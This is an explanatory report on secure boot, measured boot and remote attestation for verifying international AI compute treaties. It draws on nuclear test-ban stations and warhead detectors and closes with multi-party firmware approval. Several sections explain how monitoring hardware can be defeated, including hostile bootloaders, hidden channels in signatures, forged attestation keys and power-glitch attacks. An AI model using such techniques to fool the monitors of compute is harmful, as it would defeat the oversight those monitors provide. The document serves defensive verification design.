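# Secure boot and measured boot in hardware for verifying AI treaties

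## How a chip checks or records the software it starts

Secure boot and measured boot are two ways for a computer chip to check or record the software it runs from the moment it receives power. In secure boot, which some engineers call "verified boot", each stage of the start-up process checks a digital signature on the next stage and refuses to run it if the check fails. In measured boot, each stage records a fingerprint of the next in protected storage, then runs it regardless of the fingerprint. Makers of computers, phones and cars use these methods mainly to defend against malware.

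Secure boot and measured boot matter for international agreements on AI because these agreements may rely on chips to report how they are used. States that agree to limit the computing power anyone may use to train a model will want to check on each other, and one way to do so is to have the chips, or devices attached to them, report on the work they perform. The party or body that checks compliance is the verifier. What the verifier learns from a chip depends on the chip's firmware, and anyone who can replace the firmware unnoticed can make the chip report anything. Every such scheme therefore has to address who can change the firmware and who would find out.

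NIST, the US standards institute, defines firmware as software that provides low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in memory when the power is off. Much firmware never changes during a device's life. But vendors update the firmware of data-centre chips to fix faults, and each update is also an opportunity to install other code.

### Hashes, signatures, fuses and the root of trust

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always gives 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody has found a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. When a device records the hash of a piece of code or configuration during start-up, that hash is called a measurement.

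Digital signatures use a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it can give to anyone. In the usual scheme, which O'Donoghue (2025) describes for the chip company Qualcomm in *Secure Boot*, the signer hashes the firmware's header, code and data together, then uses the private key to compute a signature from that hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file. The check doesn't show what the file does. The signing authority is whoever holds the private key that produces signatures a chip will accept. For most commercial chips, that is the company that designed them.

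A chip must store the public key where an attacker cannot rewrite it, since a chip with a replaced key would accept the attacker's signatures. The key can be stored in read-only memory (ROM), whose contents the factory builds into the circuit, or in fuses, which are tiny elements on the chip that the manufacturer can set once and nobody can reset. A chip often saves space by storing only a hash of the public key in its fuses. The full key then comes with the firmware, and the chip hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) lists public keys of 1,312 to 2,592 bytes for ML-DSA, a signature method meant to withstand quantum computers, while a SHA-256 hash of any of those keys takes 32 bytes.

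Some small controllers, such as those in cars, use a secret key stored on the device, rather than a key pair, to check their firmware. O'Donoghue warns that an attacker may extract this key from one device and, if many devices share it, use it to authorize code for all of them. This method would be a poor choice for a treaty device that sits for years on the territory of the state it monitors.

The rest of the start-up process relies on a small part of the chip, usually fixed at manufacture, that nothing else checks. Engineers call this part the root of trust. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), an industry specification for security chips, defines a root of trust as a component that must behave as expected because "its misbehavior cannot be detected". The specification calls for three roots of trust, one to make measurements, one to store them and one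 to report them.

### One start-up under secure boot

A device that starts in three stages shows the difference between secure boot and measured boot. The example comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. The device has start-up code in ROM, a bootloader (a short program that finds and starts the main software) and an operating system kernel. The bootloader and the kernel are stored in ordinary rewritable memory.

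Under secure boot the device starts as follows.

1. The processor begins with the code in ROM. That code reads the bootloader, its signature and the signer's public key, hashes the public key and compares the hash with the fuses.
2. The ROM code hashes the bootloader and checks the signature against that hash. If the check fails, the device stops there.
3. The bootloader runs. It reads the kernel and checks the kernel's signature with a public key that it carries inside itself.
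4. If that check passes as well, the kernel runs. If it fails, the whole process halts, even though the bootloader was in order.

The bootloader's public key doesn't need to be stored in fuses, because the ROM code has already checked the bootloader and everything in it. The whole chain therefore depends on one fused hash.

A signature on old software stays valid after a newer version replaces it. If a vendor signed version 5 of the kernel, found a serious flaw in it and issued version 6, anyone who can write to the device's memory could put version 5 back and use the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this. The chip stores a minimum version number, in fuses or other protected memory, and refuses signed firmware with a lower number. O'Donoghue counts rollback protection among three basic requirements of secure boot, along with running only authorized software and detecting any alteration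 of it.

A chip can check its firmware without a signature. *Understanding the UEFI Secure Boot Chain* (Yao and Zimmer, 2021), a guide by two Intel engineers, notes that the stored policy can be a hash of the firmware itself instead of a hash of a public key. A chip with a firmware hash in its fuses will only ever accept that one build. This leaves no signing authority for a government to pressure, but it also means nobody can fix the firmware's faults, so vendors of complicated chips prefer signatures. If a private signing key leaks, however, the vendor must replace the public key in every device.

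### The same start-up under measured boot

Measured boot records a hash of each piece of software without checking its signature. The ROM code hashes the bootloader, sends the hash to protected storage and starts the bootloader. The bootloader then does the same with the kernel.

The protected storage is usually a register in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor that sits beside the main processor or inside it. A TPM has 24 such registers, and no software can write a value of its choice into them. The only way for software to add an entry is an operation called "extend", which replaces the register's value by a hash of the old value joined to the new measurement:

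new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means that one string follows directly after the other. Let the register start at zero, let m₁ be the measurement of the bootloader and m₂ that of the kernel. Then

v₀ = 0
v₁ = H(v₀ ‖ m₁)
v₂ = H(v₁ ‖ m₂) = H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂)

The last value depends on both measurements and on their order. A register of 32 bytes can therefore stand for any number of stages.

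Suppose somebody has replaced the bootloader with a hostile one, whose measurement is m₁′. The ROM code hashes it before it runs, so the register already holds v₁′ = H(0 ‖ m₁′) when the hostile code gets control. To pass as an honest start, the hostile bootloader must make the register end at v₂. It can only extend the register, not write v₂ to it directly, so it needs some string x for which H(v₁′ ‖ x) equals H(v₁ ‖ m₂). Since v₁′ and v₁ differ, this means finding a second input with the same hash as a given one, which takes on the order of 2²⁵⁶ attempts for SHA-256. D'Onghia and Lioy note that a quantum computer would halve the exponent, and they recommend longer hashes such as SHA-384 for that reason.

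The hostile bootloader can still falsify the record of what runs after it. It can hash a legitimate kernel, extend the register with that hash and then start a different kernel. But it cannot remove the entry about itself, because an earlier stage made that entry before the hostile code ran. A measurement record is therefore reliable up to and including the entry for the first hostile stage, and unreliable after that. If the hostile stage is the ROM code, the whole record is unreliable.

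A reader cannot recover the individual measurements from the final register value, because a hash cannot be reversed. The device therefore keeps a log of them in ordinary memory. The log needs no protection against false entries, since a reader can repeat the extend operations and check the result against the register. It is much harder to establish that every component that ran has an entry, as Lacko and Švenda found on actual Linux systems (*TPMSpy*, 2026).

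The value of such a record to a treaty depends on whether it identifies the code itself or only who signed it. The Trusted Computing Group describes both methods. If the device records the hash of the code, the reader has to know which hashes belong to good code. If it records the signer, the reader only has to know which signers to accept. Recording the signer is convenient where software comes from many suppliers and changes weekly, but two different programs with the same signer leave the same record, so an inspector can't tell which one ran. The specification suggests recording both where possible, partly because a reader who has only hashes finds it hard to learn which versions the vendor has since withdrawn.

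### Remote attestation, step by step

A verifier can use a register value from a chip in another country only if the value arrives in a form that the chip's owner could not have faked. The procedure for this is called remote attestation. It depends on a device key, which is a private key unique to one chip, and on an endorsement, which is a certificate, normally from the manufacturer, that the device key belongs to a genuine chip.

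1. The verifier sends the device a random number that it has never used before.
2. The device signs its measurements together with that random number, using the device key. The signed statement is the attestation report.
3. The device returns the report with its log and its endorsement.
4. The verifier checks the manufacturer's signature on the endorsement, and then uses the public key in the endorsement to check the signature on the report. It also checks that the random number is the one it sent.
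5. The verifier replays the log to see that it yields the register values in the report. It then compares each measurement with a reference value, the measurement it expects from approved firmware.

The random number prevents the device's owner from saving a clean report, loading other firmware and then sending the old report when asked. However, Birkholz and colleagues observe that although the signature must be newer than the random number, the measurements inside may be much older. For example, a chip that last started in March will still report its March measurements in September. If an attacker has since exploited a flaw to take over the running software, the report will look the same as before. A verifier can reduce the problem by requiring occasional restarts.

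The device key must be unable to sign anything else that looks like a report, or the owner could use it to sign a forged one. The TPM specification prevents this with a fixed marker. Every message that the TPM composes from its own state begins with the marker, and its attestation keys cannot sign outside data that begins with it.

Endorsement can come from more than one source. A verifier that trusts the manufacturer's certificate accepts every chip the manufacturer has vouched for. Birkholz and colleagues also describe verifiers that store the public keys of particular devices, after a security analysis of each, and owners who issue certificates only for their own machines. Parties to a treaty could similarly register each chip's public key when it is installed, with both sides present. They would then depend on the manufacturer's honesty only up to that day.

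Someone must also choose how step 5 matches measurements against reference values. According to the IETF draft *RATS Endorsements* (2026), a manufacturer may suggest a method, but the verifier's owner decides. The parties to a treaty must therefore settle who writes the matching rule, and whether a measurement that matches no reference value counts as a violation, a query or a clerical matter.

### Signed or unsigned, published or unpublished

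Firmware can carry a valid signature without outsiders knowing what it contains. Firmware counts as published here if anyone can obtain its source code and compute its measurement from it. Computing the measurement requires a reproducible build, which produces the same binary, bit for bit, from the same source code, no matter who runs it. Without one, two engineers who compile the same source may get different hashes, and neither can confirm that the code in the chip matches that source.

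| | Published firmware | Unpublished firmware |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed** | Secure boot runs it. Measured boot runs it, and the measurement matches a reference value. | Secure boot runs it. Measured boot runs it, and the measurement matches no reference value. |
| **Unsigned** | Secure boot refuses it. Measured boot runs it, and the measurement matches a reference value. | Secure boot refuses it. Measured boot runs it, and the measurement matches no reference value. |

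The upper right cell matters most for a treaty. A government could order a chip company to prepare special firmware that under-reports activity or passes data out, for use on the chips in one foreign country. The company would sign it with its usual key. A chip with only secure boot would start this firmware just as it starts the ordinary version, because the chip checks only that the signature is valid. On a chip with measured boot, the next attestation report would contain a hash that nobody can reproduce from the published source.

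The verifier learns only that unfamiliar code ran, though, not what the code does. The company may explain that it was an urgent security repair whose source will follow next week. The code has also had time to do its work, since measured boot does not stop anything from running. Detection also depends on reference values that come from published code. If the verifier takes its list from the company, the company can add the special version's hash, and the verifier can no longer distinguish the upper right cell from the upper left.

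If the technical teams of two treaty parties find a flaw in the firmware that counts a chip's computations, correct it together and publish the result, a chip with secure boot will not run the corrected version until the signing authority signs it. The holder of the signing key can therefore block good code as well as admit bad code. A vendor or its government could stall a treaty by refusing to sign the correction, even if it never signed bad code.

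Yao and Zimmer note that many systems use secure boot and measured boot together. The chip then refuses to start unsigned code and records the signed code it starts. The signing authority can still put any software it likes on the chip, but it can't do so secretly.

### Four powers over one chip

"Trusting the vendor" means trusting it with at least four different powers, which are often overlooked in commercial practice because one company usually has them all. Birkholz and colleagues define the endorser and the supplier of reference values as separate roles, but note that one organisation may hold both and that each is typically a manufacturer.

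Signing firmware is the power to decide what a chip with secure boot will run. Its abuse looks like the special version described above.

Whoever endorses device keys can certify that a key belongs to a genuine chip. Someone who abuses this power can make a key pair on a laptop, certify it, and sign attestation reports with any measurements they like, and those reports will pass every check. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish keys that the factory generates outside the chip and copies in from keys that the chip generates itself and never releases. If the factory generated the keys and kept copies, anyone who holds the copies can forge reports that appear to come from real, installed chips, with no new certificate to arouse suspicion.

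Whoever supplies the reference values decides which measurements are acceptable, and can approve a hostile build by listing its hash.

Whoever makes a chip's unchangeable first code, the ROM code, can make it record the hash of the published bootloader and start a different one. No report will show this, because measurement begins with the ROM code. In some designs the first stage also measures itself, but a stage written to deceive would record the expected hash instead of its own. The Trusted Computing Group relies on certificates about how the manufacturer built the part and on expert evaluation, and does not claim that any outside test could show whether the first code can be trusted.

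Measured boot removes the need to trust that the signing authority signs only approved firmware. A verifier that receives attestation reports and knows which hashes to expect would see any unapproved code in the record. The verifier must still trust the chip's first code, whoever endorses the device keys, and whoever publishes the expected hashes, because the record depends on all three. A treaty could reduce the last two dependencies by separately requiring registration of device keys at installation and publication of reproducible builds, which let anyone compute the expected hashes. Newer designs, such as the open-source root of trust Caliptra, which derives the keys of later boot stages from measurements of earlier ones, still depend on trustworthy first code.

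### The host state and the vendor state

Two governments are well placed to interfere with a monitored chip. The host state is the one where the hardware runs, so it can get physical access to the chip. The vendor state is the one whose law binds the company that designs the chip or signs its firmware. If an American chip runs in a data centre in a Gulf state, that state is the host state and the United States is the vendor state.

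The host state has physical control of the machines, so it can order the operator to open the building, take a machine away for a month and examine it in a laboratory. Birkholz and colleagues list the attacks that a highly protected device must resist there, including removing the chip's casing, disturbing its power supply or clock during a check, and reading secrets from its power consumption. A successful attack might make the chip skip a signature check, or reveal the device key, which would let the host forge attestation reports. The host can also rewrite ordinary memory at will, which is why rollback protection matters. By law it can keep inspectors out or forbid the operator to answer the verifier. The verifier would notice the lack of an answer, and a treaty can treat it as a breach. The host state does not have the signing key, so it cannot make an intact chip with secure boot accept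 its own code.

Depending on its law, the vendor state may compel the company to sign a special version of the firmware, certify a false device key, add a hash to the list of reference values or alter the ROM of the next generation of chips, and it may forbid the company to mention the order. It can only demand what the company is able to do. The company has no copies of the device keys to hand over if the chips generated their own, and its signature won't make a chip accept different firmware if the fuses hold a firmware hash and no key. The vendor state normally has no physical access to a chip once it is installed abroad, but it may have had ample access before shipment.

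Secure boot on its own protects the vendor's side against the host. Measured boot with published firmware gives the host and everyone else some protection against the vendor's side, as long as those who hold the three remaining powers are honest. The vendor and the host can also be in the same state, as with an American chip in an American data centre. That state's government then has the machine and, through the company, the firmware key, the endorsements and the list of reference values, so a foreign verifier that relies on the chip alone cannot independently check the government's claims.

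## Seismic stations and warhead detectors in nuclear arms control

Decades before anyone proposed monitoring AI chips, nuclear arms control had to deal with equipment that one state houses and another distrusts. A treaty that bans all nuclear tests needs seismometers near the places where a test might happen, and many of those places are inside the states under suspicion. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, spent nearly two decades working on unattended stations for such a treaty, and the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described their solution in a series of papers. Simmons called the state where a station stands the "host" and the verifier, which relies on the station's data, the "monitor".

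These designs had to satisfy a host and a monitor who each expected the other to cheat, as hardware for verifying an AI treaty would. They did not use secure boot or measured boot. Simmons's papers are older than both methods, and the published descriptions of the later systems below mention neither.

### Three demands on a seismic station

The interests of the parties lead to three demands on the data.

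1. The monitor needs data that the host cannot forge. The host controls the land, the power supply and the communication line, so it could replace the record of an explosion with the record of a quiet day.
2. The host needs to read everything the station sends. Otherwise a sealed foreign device on its territory could transmit whatever its makers had built it to collect.
3. A third party must be able to settle a dispute. If the monitor announces a test and the host replies that the monitor invented the data, other states need a way to find out who is lying.

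Ordinary encryption would satisfy the monitor but alarm the host, which could not read the messages. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes an alternative called "authentication without secrecy". Suppose a reading is 48 bits long. The station adds 16 zeros to the end and encrypts all 64 bits together, with a cipher that makes every output bit depend on every input bit. The monitor decrypts the message and accepts it only if the result ends in 16 zeros. Only 2⁴⁸ of the 2⁶⁴ possible encrypted messages pass this test, so a forger without the key has one chance in 65,536 with each guess. The host also receives the means to decrypt the message, and can check that it contains only a reading and 16 zeros.

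The timing of that last step is a problem if the station and the monitor share a single key for encryption and decryption, because a host that has the key in advance can encrypt false readings that the monitor will accept. The monitor therefore gives the host each key only after the station has sent the message, and the station then switches to a new key. Until the host receives the key, it has to trust that the message contains only readings, and Simmons notes that the host may find this risk unacceptable if the message is very long.

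A shared key also makes it impossible to settle disputes. If the monitor shows other states an encrypted record of an explosion, together with the key, they can decrypt it and confirm that it ends in 16 zeros. But the monitor could have used the same key to encrypt an invented explosion, so the record proves nothing to anyone who doesn't already believe the monitor.

Public-key methods remove the conflict over timing. The station encrypts or signs each message with a private key, and everybody else receives only the matching public key, which they can use to check messages but not to create them. The host can then inspect each message before letting it leave, and any other state can make the same check later. However, the monitor knows any private key it installed, so it could still sign data for an explosion that never happened, and the host could still accuse it of having done so.

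Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, solves this by chaining two or more authentication channels, so that each participant only has to trust the part it contributed. For example, a station could contain one signing unit from the host and one from the monitor, and a reading would count only if both had signed it. Neither party has the other's key, so the host cannot erase an explosion and the monitor cannot invent one. A third state that expects the two to collude can add its own unit. According to Simmons, a forgery then requires all the parties to conspire, no data has to be kept secret from any of them, and no party acting alone can weaken the others' confidence in the data. For instance, a host that regretted a genuine record could not discredit it by publishing its own key, because the other signatures would still be valid.

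Simmons's solution is limited because it assumes that a sound data-collection system already exists and that the parties can cheat only by forging, altering or resending the data. If someone changed the software that turns the sensor's signal into numbers, every unit would put a valid signature on false readings. Measured boot addresses this problem, which Simmons set aside.

### How a signature can carry hidden bits

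The host's demand to read everything was harder to meet than it looked. In *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, Simmons (1984) imagined two prisoners who want to plan an escape but can exchange messages only through a warden who reads them. Simmons showed that the prisoners can hide a second message inside the part of the first that proves it is genuine, and called this hidden path a "subliminal channel".

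In the simplest case, the signer secretly has two private keys that both work with the same public key. The signer uses one to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts the message, finds the expected reading and lets it through. The intended recipient, who knows both private keys, works out which one produced the message and so learns one bit.

Some signature methods allow much longer hidden messages because they use a fresh random number for every signature. One is the cryptographer Taher ElGamal's method. The signer keeps a number u secret and publishes a prime p, a suitable base ω and the public key k = ω^u mod p, where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. To sign a reading m, the signer does the following:

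- Choose a secret random number r that has no common factor with p − 1.
- Compute x = ω^r mod p.
- Find the y for which m = ux + ry (mod p − 1).

The signature is the pair (x, y). Anyone can check it by testing whether ω^m = k^x · x^y (mod p). A correctly generated signature passes because k^x · x^y equals ω^(ux + ry), which is ω^m.

The check works for any permitted r, so the signer can use the hidden message as r instead of a random number. A recipient who knows u can recover it by solving the signing equation for r, which gives r = (m − ux)/y (mod p − 1) whenever that division is possible. For example, let p = 11, ω = 2 and u = 3, so that the public key is 8, and let the reading m be 5. With r = 3 the signature is (8, 7), and with r = 9 it is (6, 3). Both sides of the check equal 10 in each case, so the host sees two valid signatures on the same reading. A recipient who knows u recovers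 3 from the first signature and 9 from the second.

With numbers of realistic size, the hidden message can be as long as the open one. Simmons argues that an outsider would find it as hard to detect the channel as to break the signature method. DSA, a US government standard based on ElGamal's method, originally produced 40-byte signatures, each of which can hide almost 20 bytes.

Reading such a hidden message requires the private key, which can also be used to forge signatures. A monitor that installed the key itself already has it. A device can also send a few hidden bits to someone who doesn't have the key, by trying random numbers until the signature ends in the right bits. Sending ten bits takes about a thousand tries.

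*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a scheme the United States was considering in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed signatures that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge. Ten bits hidden in a message would be enough to identify one silo among 1,000, and a Soviet attack plan could have used that information. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the US National Security Agency accepted that bits could be hidden this way in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice. The post relies on Simmons's account and doesn't include the agency's.

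Hidden bits in signatures can sometimes be prevented. If a signature method permits only one valid signature for each message, the signer cannot hide bits in its choice of signature. The host and the monitor can also agree on how often the device may sign.

Secure boot and measured boot differ in their risk of leaking information from the host. Secure boot only requires firmware and signatures to enter the host's territory, whereas measured boot is useful to a foreign verifier only if a signed attestation report leaves it. The host can check everything the report states openly, but it can't tell whether whoever wrote the signing code chose the signature's random number to carry a hidden message. At 20 bytes per report, this hidden channel is far too narrow to smuggle out an AI model, but two reports could carry a 32-byte encryption key. A host that accepts secure boot may therefore reasonably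 refuse measured boot until it has examined the signing method.

### How test-ban stations sign their data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has not entered into force, but its organization in Vienna already runs the monitoring network. The treaty provides for 321 stations: 170 seismic, 11 hydroacoustic (listening under water), 60 infrasound and 80 that sample the air for radioactive material. Sandia researchers worked on the stations' security in the 1990s. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended authentication at all critical stations. Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* pointed out that signatures also require a trustworthy system for creating and distributing keys.

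Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), staff of the organization, describe the resulting system in the handbook chapter *CTBTO*. Each station signs its data with a private key stored in a tamper-resistant hardware device, which reports any attempt to interfere with the key. Stations that send data continuously pack the data into frames. In the newer of two data formats, the station signs each sensor channel in a frame separately and then signs the whole frame. Frames carry sequence numbers, so missing frames can be detected. Seismic stations also report whether the door or lid of their equipment vault is open. Commands sent from Vienna to calibrate seismic stations are also signed, and the station checks the signature before acting on them. Secure boot uses a similar signature check, but for firmware instead of commands.

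The organization operates the infrastructure that certifies the stations' public keys, but it does not handle the private keys alone. In April 2026 it held a three-day course, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, for people nominated by signatory states to look after station keys. They learn to generate key pairs, request certificates and install them on the commercial digitizers that turn sensor signals into numbers. National operators therefore largely control the creation of device keys, while the international organization certifies them. As with device keys generated in a factory, it matters who is present when a key is created and could keep a copy.

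*Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, by Crawford and Chadwick, describes one way to certify a monitoring station's key. The paper does not name the international organization it studied, but it was probably the test-ban organization, given its global network, hydroacoustic sensors and 1999 project start. A team at the station generates the key pair and sends the public key to a key centre in messages signed by the on-site observers. At the centre, at least m of n authorized officers must agree that the messages are genuine before the system issues a certificate. The designers first wanted to enforce this mathematically, by splitting the certifying key so that several holders would have to combine their parts. They gave up the idea because several member states insisted on DSA, for which no practical splitting method existed.

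The reason for that insistence was that RSA, the main alternative, can encrypt messages as well as sign them, and governments did not want to spread encryption technology around the world. DSA keys could in principle only sign. But DSA belongs to the same family as ElGamal's method and has the same room for hidden messages. A station that signs one frame every ten seconds produces 8,640 signatures a day, which could hide about 170 kilobytes if someone outside knew its private key.

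Crawford and Chadwick call the system a qualified success. About a quarter to a third of the stations were sending signed data when they wrote, and users who understood the system trusted it, though they disliked the extra work. Some details were unfinished, such as a rule requiring more than one person to issue a command. They also conclude that much of the trust came from the number of stations, sensor types and nationalities involved, as well as the signatures.

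An explosion large enough to matter is detected by instruments in several countries, so falsified data from one station would conflict with data from the others. Few instruments outside a data centre could confirm what a particular chip has computed. An AI treaty that used the same signing arrangements would therefore depend much more on each device reporting accurately.

The station design also does not settle who can change the code. The signatures show that the data came from the holder of a station's key and that nobody altered them in transit, but they do not show which software produced the data. Crawford and Chadwick mention two partial remedies. The designers placed the signing step as close to the sensor as they could, and some contractors deposited their source code so that the organization could review it. Neither lets the organization check whether a station is now running the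 reviewed code.

### Warhead detectors: authentication against certification

Inspectors who verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads want to confirm that the object in a container is a warhead, but measuring its radiation would also reveal secrets of its design. Engineers therefore put the detector behind an information barrier, a combination of equipment and procedures that processes the measurement internally and releases only an agreed result, such as a green or red light.

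The monitor fears that this device will show green for a dummy warhead, and the host fears that it will reveal the warhead's design. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, gives the usual names for the checks that address these fears. Authentication is the monitor's check that the equipment works as specified and that nobody has modified it to falsify results. (In Simmons's papers, the word applies only to messages.) Certification is the host's check that the equipment does not reveal sensitive information. Small details can matter for certification because, as Tolk notes, the monitor could infer from a short counting time that the radiation source is strong.

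The US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory applied the seismic principle to this setting. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe a "Red Box" that checks that data come from genuine monitoring equipment, signs them and gives them to the host. The host reviews the data before passing them to the monitor.

Norway and the United Kingdom agreed on a design for an information barrier, and each built a prototype in 2009 (UK Government, 2012). Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a later version, a battery-powered device made from standard electronic components. It measures gamma radiation, estimates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 and reports only whether the ratio exceeds an agreed threshold. The partners tested it on plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and later improved its accuracy.

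The partners also wrote the software twice, once in the programming language Ada and once in assembly code, to learn whether one version would be easier to authenticate. Assembly code corresponds closely to the instructions a processor executes, whereas an inspector who reads Ada code also has to trust the compiler, the program that translates it into binary code. Tolk therefore recommends buying compilers anonymously. An AI treaty would face the same problem with its firmware, and reproducible builds address part of it.

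Norway and the United Kingdom stress that their device is a research tool and that several factors would make it hard to use in practice. In an earlier exercise, in 2010, the British hosts would not describe the container or the building in detail, so the Norwegian inspectors could not judge whether someone might deceive the detector from outside. A device that both sides trust can still give a wrong answer if one side controls its surroundings.

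### Random choice between identical copies

Each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private. If the host certifies it after the monitor authenticates it, the host could alter it during certification, and the reverse order gives the monitor the same opportunity. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes a procedure from Los Alamos National Laboratory in which neither side has to go last.

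1. The two sides design the device together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The monitor picks one copy at random for the inspection and one or more to take home. The remaining copies go into storage as spares, under the seals of both sides.
4. The monitor examines its copies in its own laboratory, where it may take them apart.
5. Both sides test the copy chosen for the inspection.
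6. They use it on the warhead.

The host has certified every copy, so it can safely let the monitor pick any of them. If the host has altered all the copies, the laboratory can find the change. If it has altered only some, the cheating works only if the monitor picks an altered copy for the inspection and an unaltered one to take home, and the monitor can improve its odds by taking more copies. Step 4 has to examine a sister copy because, as Tolk explains, the monitor cannot take a device away for examination once the device has measured a sensitive object.

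This procedure relies mainly on the laboratory examination, because testing a device on known objects can miss what Tolk calls a "hidden switch", a feature that makes it behave correctly during tests and falsely in use. MacArthur and colleagues add that the host would probably know which test object was in the machine, since every test with real warhead material must take place in the host's facility.

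MacArthur and colleagues also acknowledge several weaknesses. Both sides must guard or seal the chosen copy until the inspection, which is slow and expensive to do thoroughly. They write that people often invoke random selection without a good understanding of how it works in practice. Their analysis also assumes that both governments want the agreement to succeed.

Tolk also lists "software integrity verification", which comes close to measured boot. The inspector uses cryptography to confirm that a device's software matches a trusted copy, often without opening the sealed case. The inspector does this on demand instead of at every start. Like measured boot, this method needs a root of trust, and examining a sister copy in a laboratory is one way to gain confidence in that root.

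Tolk recommends "blind buys" to guard against component makers tampering with their chips. The parties buy processors and memory chips anonymously, and if possible buy enough from a single production lot to last the whole agreement, so that a hostile supplier doesn't know which chips to alter. This works for common parts that anyone can order. It would be much harder with data-centre AI chips, because few companies make them and buyers order them in large, conspicuous quantities.

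Random choice also suits equipment whose software never changes, because inspecting the copy in the monitor's laboratory gives evidence about the copy in the field only while both run the same code. Data-centre firmware receives regular updates, and after each one the parties would have to examine the new code and agree to it before the comparison was valid again.

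## Firmware that several parties must approve

A chip can itself check that the parties to a treaty have approved each firmware update. It stores the public keys of n named parties and accepts firmware only if at least k of them have signed it, a rule known as k-of-n approval. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, already uses a small version of this rule, requiring one signature from the vendor and one from the owner.

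*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed AI chips that would accept firmware only if a quorum of states had approved it. David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, came up with the concept, called flexHEG for short. The agency then commissioned three longer reports, which appeared in April 2025. At that time flexHEG was a design with early prototypes, and nobody sold such a chip.

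### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding two parts to an AI chip. The guarantee processor is a small open-source processor between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre. It can read the data and instructions that pass between them. For example, it could count the arithmetic operations that thousands of chips performed to train one model, and sign a statement that the total stayed below an agreed limit without revealing the total. The secure enclosure is a casing around both chips that protects them from anyone with physical access.

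The parties must approve only the guarantee processor's firmware. The vendor alone signs the AI chip's firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) therefore proposes that the guarantee processor control the only path into and out of the AI chip, so that it relies little on what happens inside. The guarantee processor could also recompute a random sample of the AI chip's results. An easier version puts the guarantee processor in the card that connects a server to the network. That card monitors network traffic directly but has to read the AI chip's memory through other components, and a skilled attacker may be able to falsify those readings.

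Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that shows traces of tampering is enough for a device that only reports on past work. If the device must enforce rules on its owner in future, the enclosure has to disable the AI chip before an intruder gets through. They think states could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

One common attack on secure boot disturbs the power supply as the chip checks a signature, which can make the chip accept an invalid one. Requiring five signatures adds little protection if the attacker only has to disturb the final decision to accept.

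### How the chip counts signatures

Petrie and Aarne give the check as a short program. It receives the firmware file, a list of signatures with the name of each signer, a list of authorized signers with their public keys, and the number k. It works as follows:

1. Hash the firmware with SHA-256, and start with an empty set of valid signers.
2. Take the next signature. If the signer is not on the authorized list, discard it. Anyone can make a key pair, so without this step an outsider could invent as many signers as the rule requires.
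3. If the signer is already in the set, discard the signature. Otherwise one party could submit its own signature k times.
4. Check the signature against the hash, using the public key on the list. If it is valid, add the signer to the set.
5. If the set now has k members, accept the firmware. If not, return to step 2. If the signatures run out first, reject the firmware.

Suppose five parties, A to E, have agreed that any three of them can approve an update. Six signatures arrive with a new version:

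| Signature from | Result | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A | Valid | 1 |
| A, a second time | Discarded, because A is already in the set | 1 |
| F | Discarded, because F is not on the list | 1 |
| B | Valid | 2 |
| C | Fails, because C signed a different build | 2 |
| D | Valid, so the chip accepts the firmware | 3 |

C may have signed its own compilation of the same source code in good faith. Without reproducible builds, C must either sign a file that somebody else compiled or not take part.

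The program does not compare version numbers, so an old version with three signatures will always pass unless the chip also has rollback protection, which Petrie and Aarne list among their requirements. The program also detects repeated signers by name rather than by key, so a party entered on the list under two names would have two votes.

### Choosing the threshold

If an update needs signatures from k of n parties, any k of them can collude to install whatever firmware they like. Blocking an update takes n − k + 1 parties, because only k − 1 are then left to sign. Raising k by one therefore means that installing hostile firmware takes one more party, but blocking a repair takes one fewer.

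The table shows this for five parties. The last two columns assume, purely for illustration, that a thief has a 10 per cent chance of obtaining each party's key and that each party has a 10 per cent chance of being unable or unwilling to sign an urgent repair, with all of these events independent.

| k | Can install | Can block | Failure this setting favours | Thief can install | Repair fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
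| 1 | Any 1 | All 5 | Hostile firmware: one government or one stolen key is enough | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | Any 2 | Any 4 | Hostile firmware, if two allies agree | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | Any 3 | Any 3 | Neither, though a bare majority can impose its will | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | Any 4 | Any 2 | Blocked repairs, if two parties refuse | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | All 5 | Any 1 | Blocked repairs: one refusal or one lost key is enough | 0.001% | 41% |

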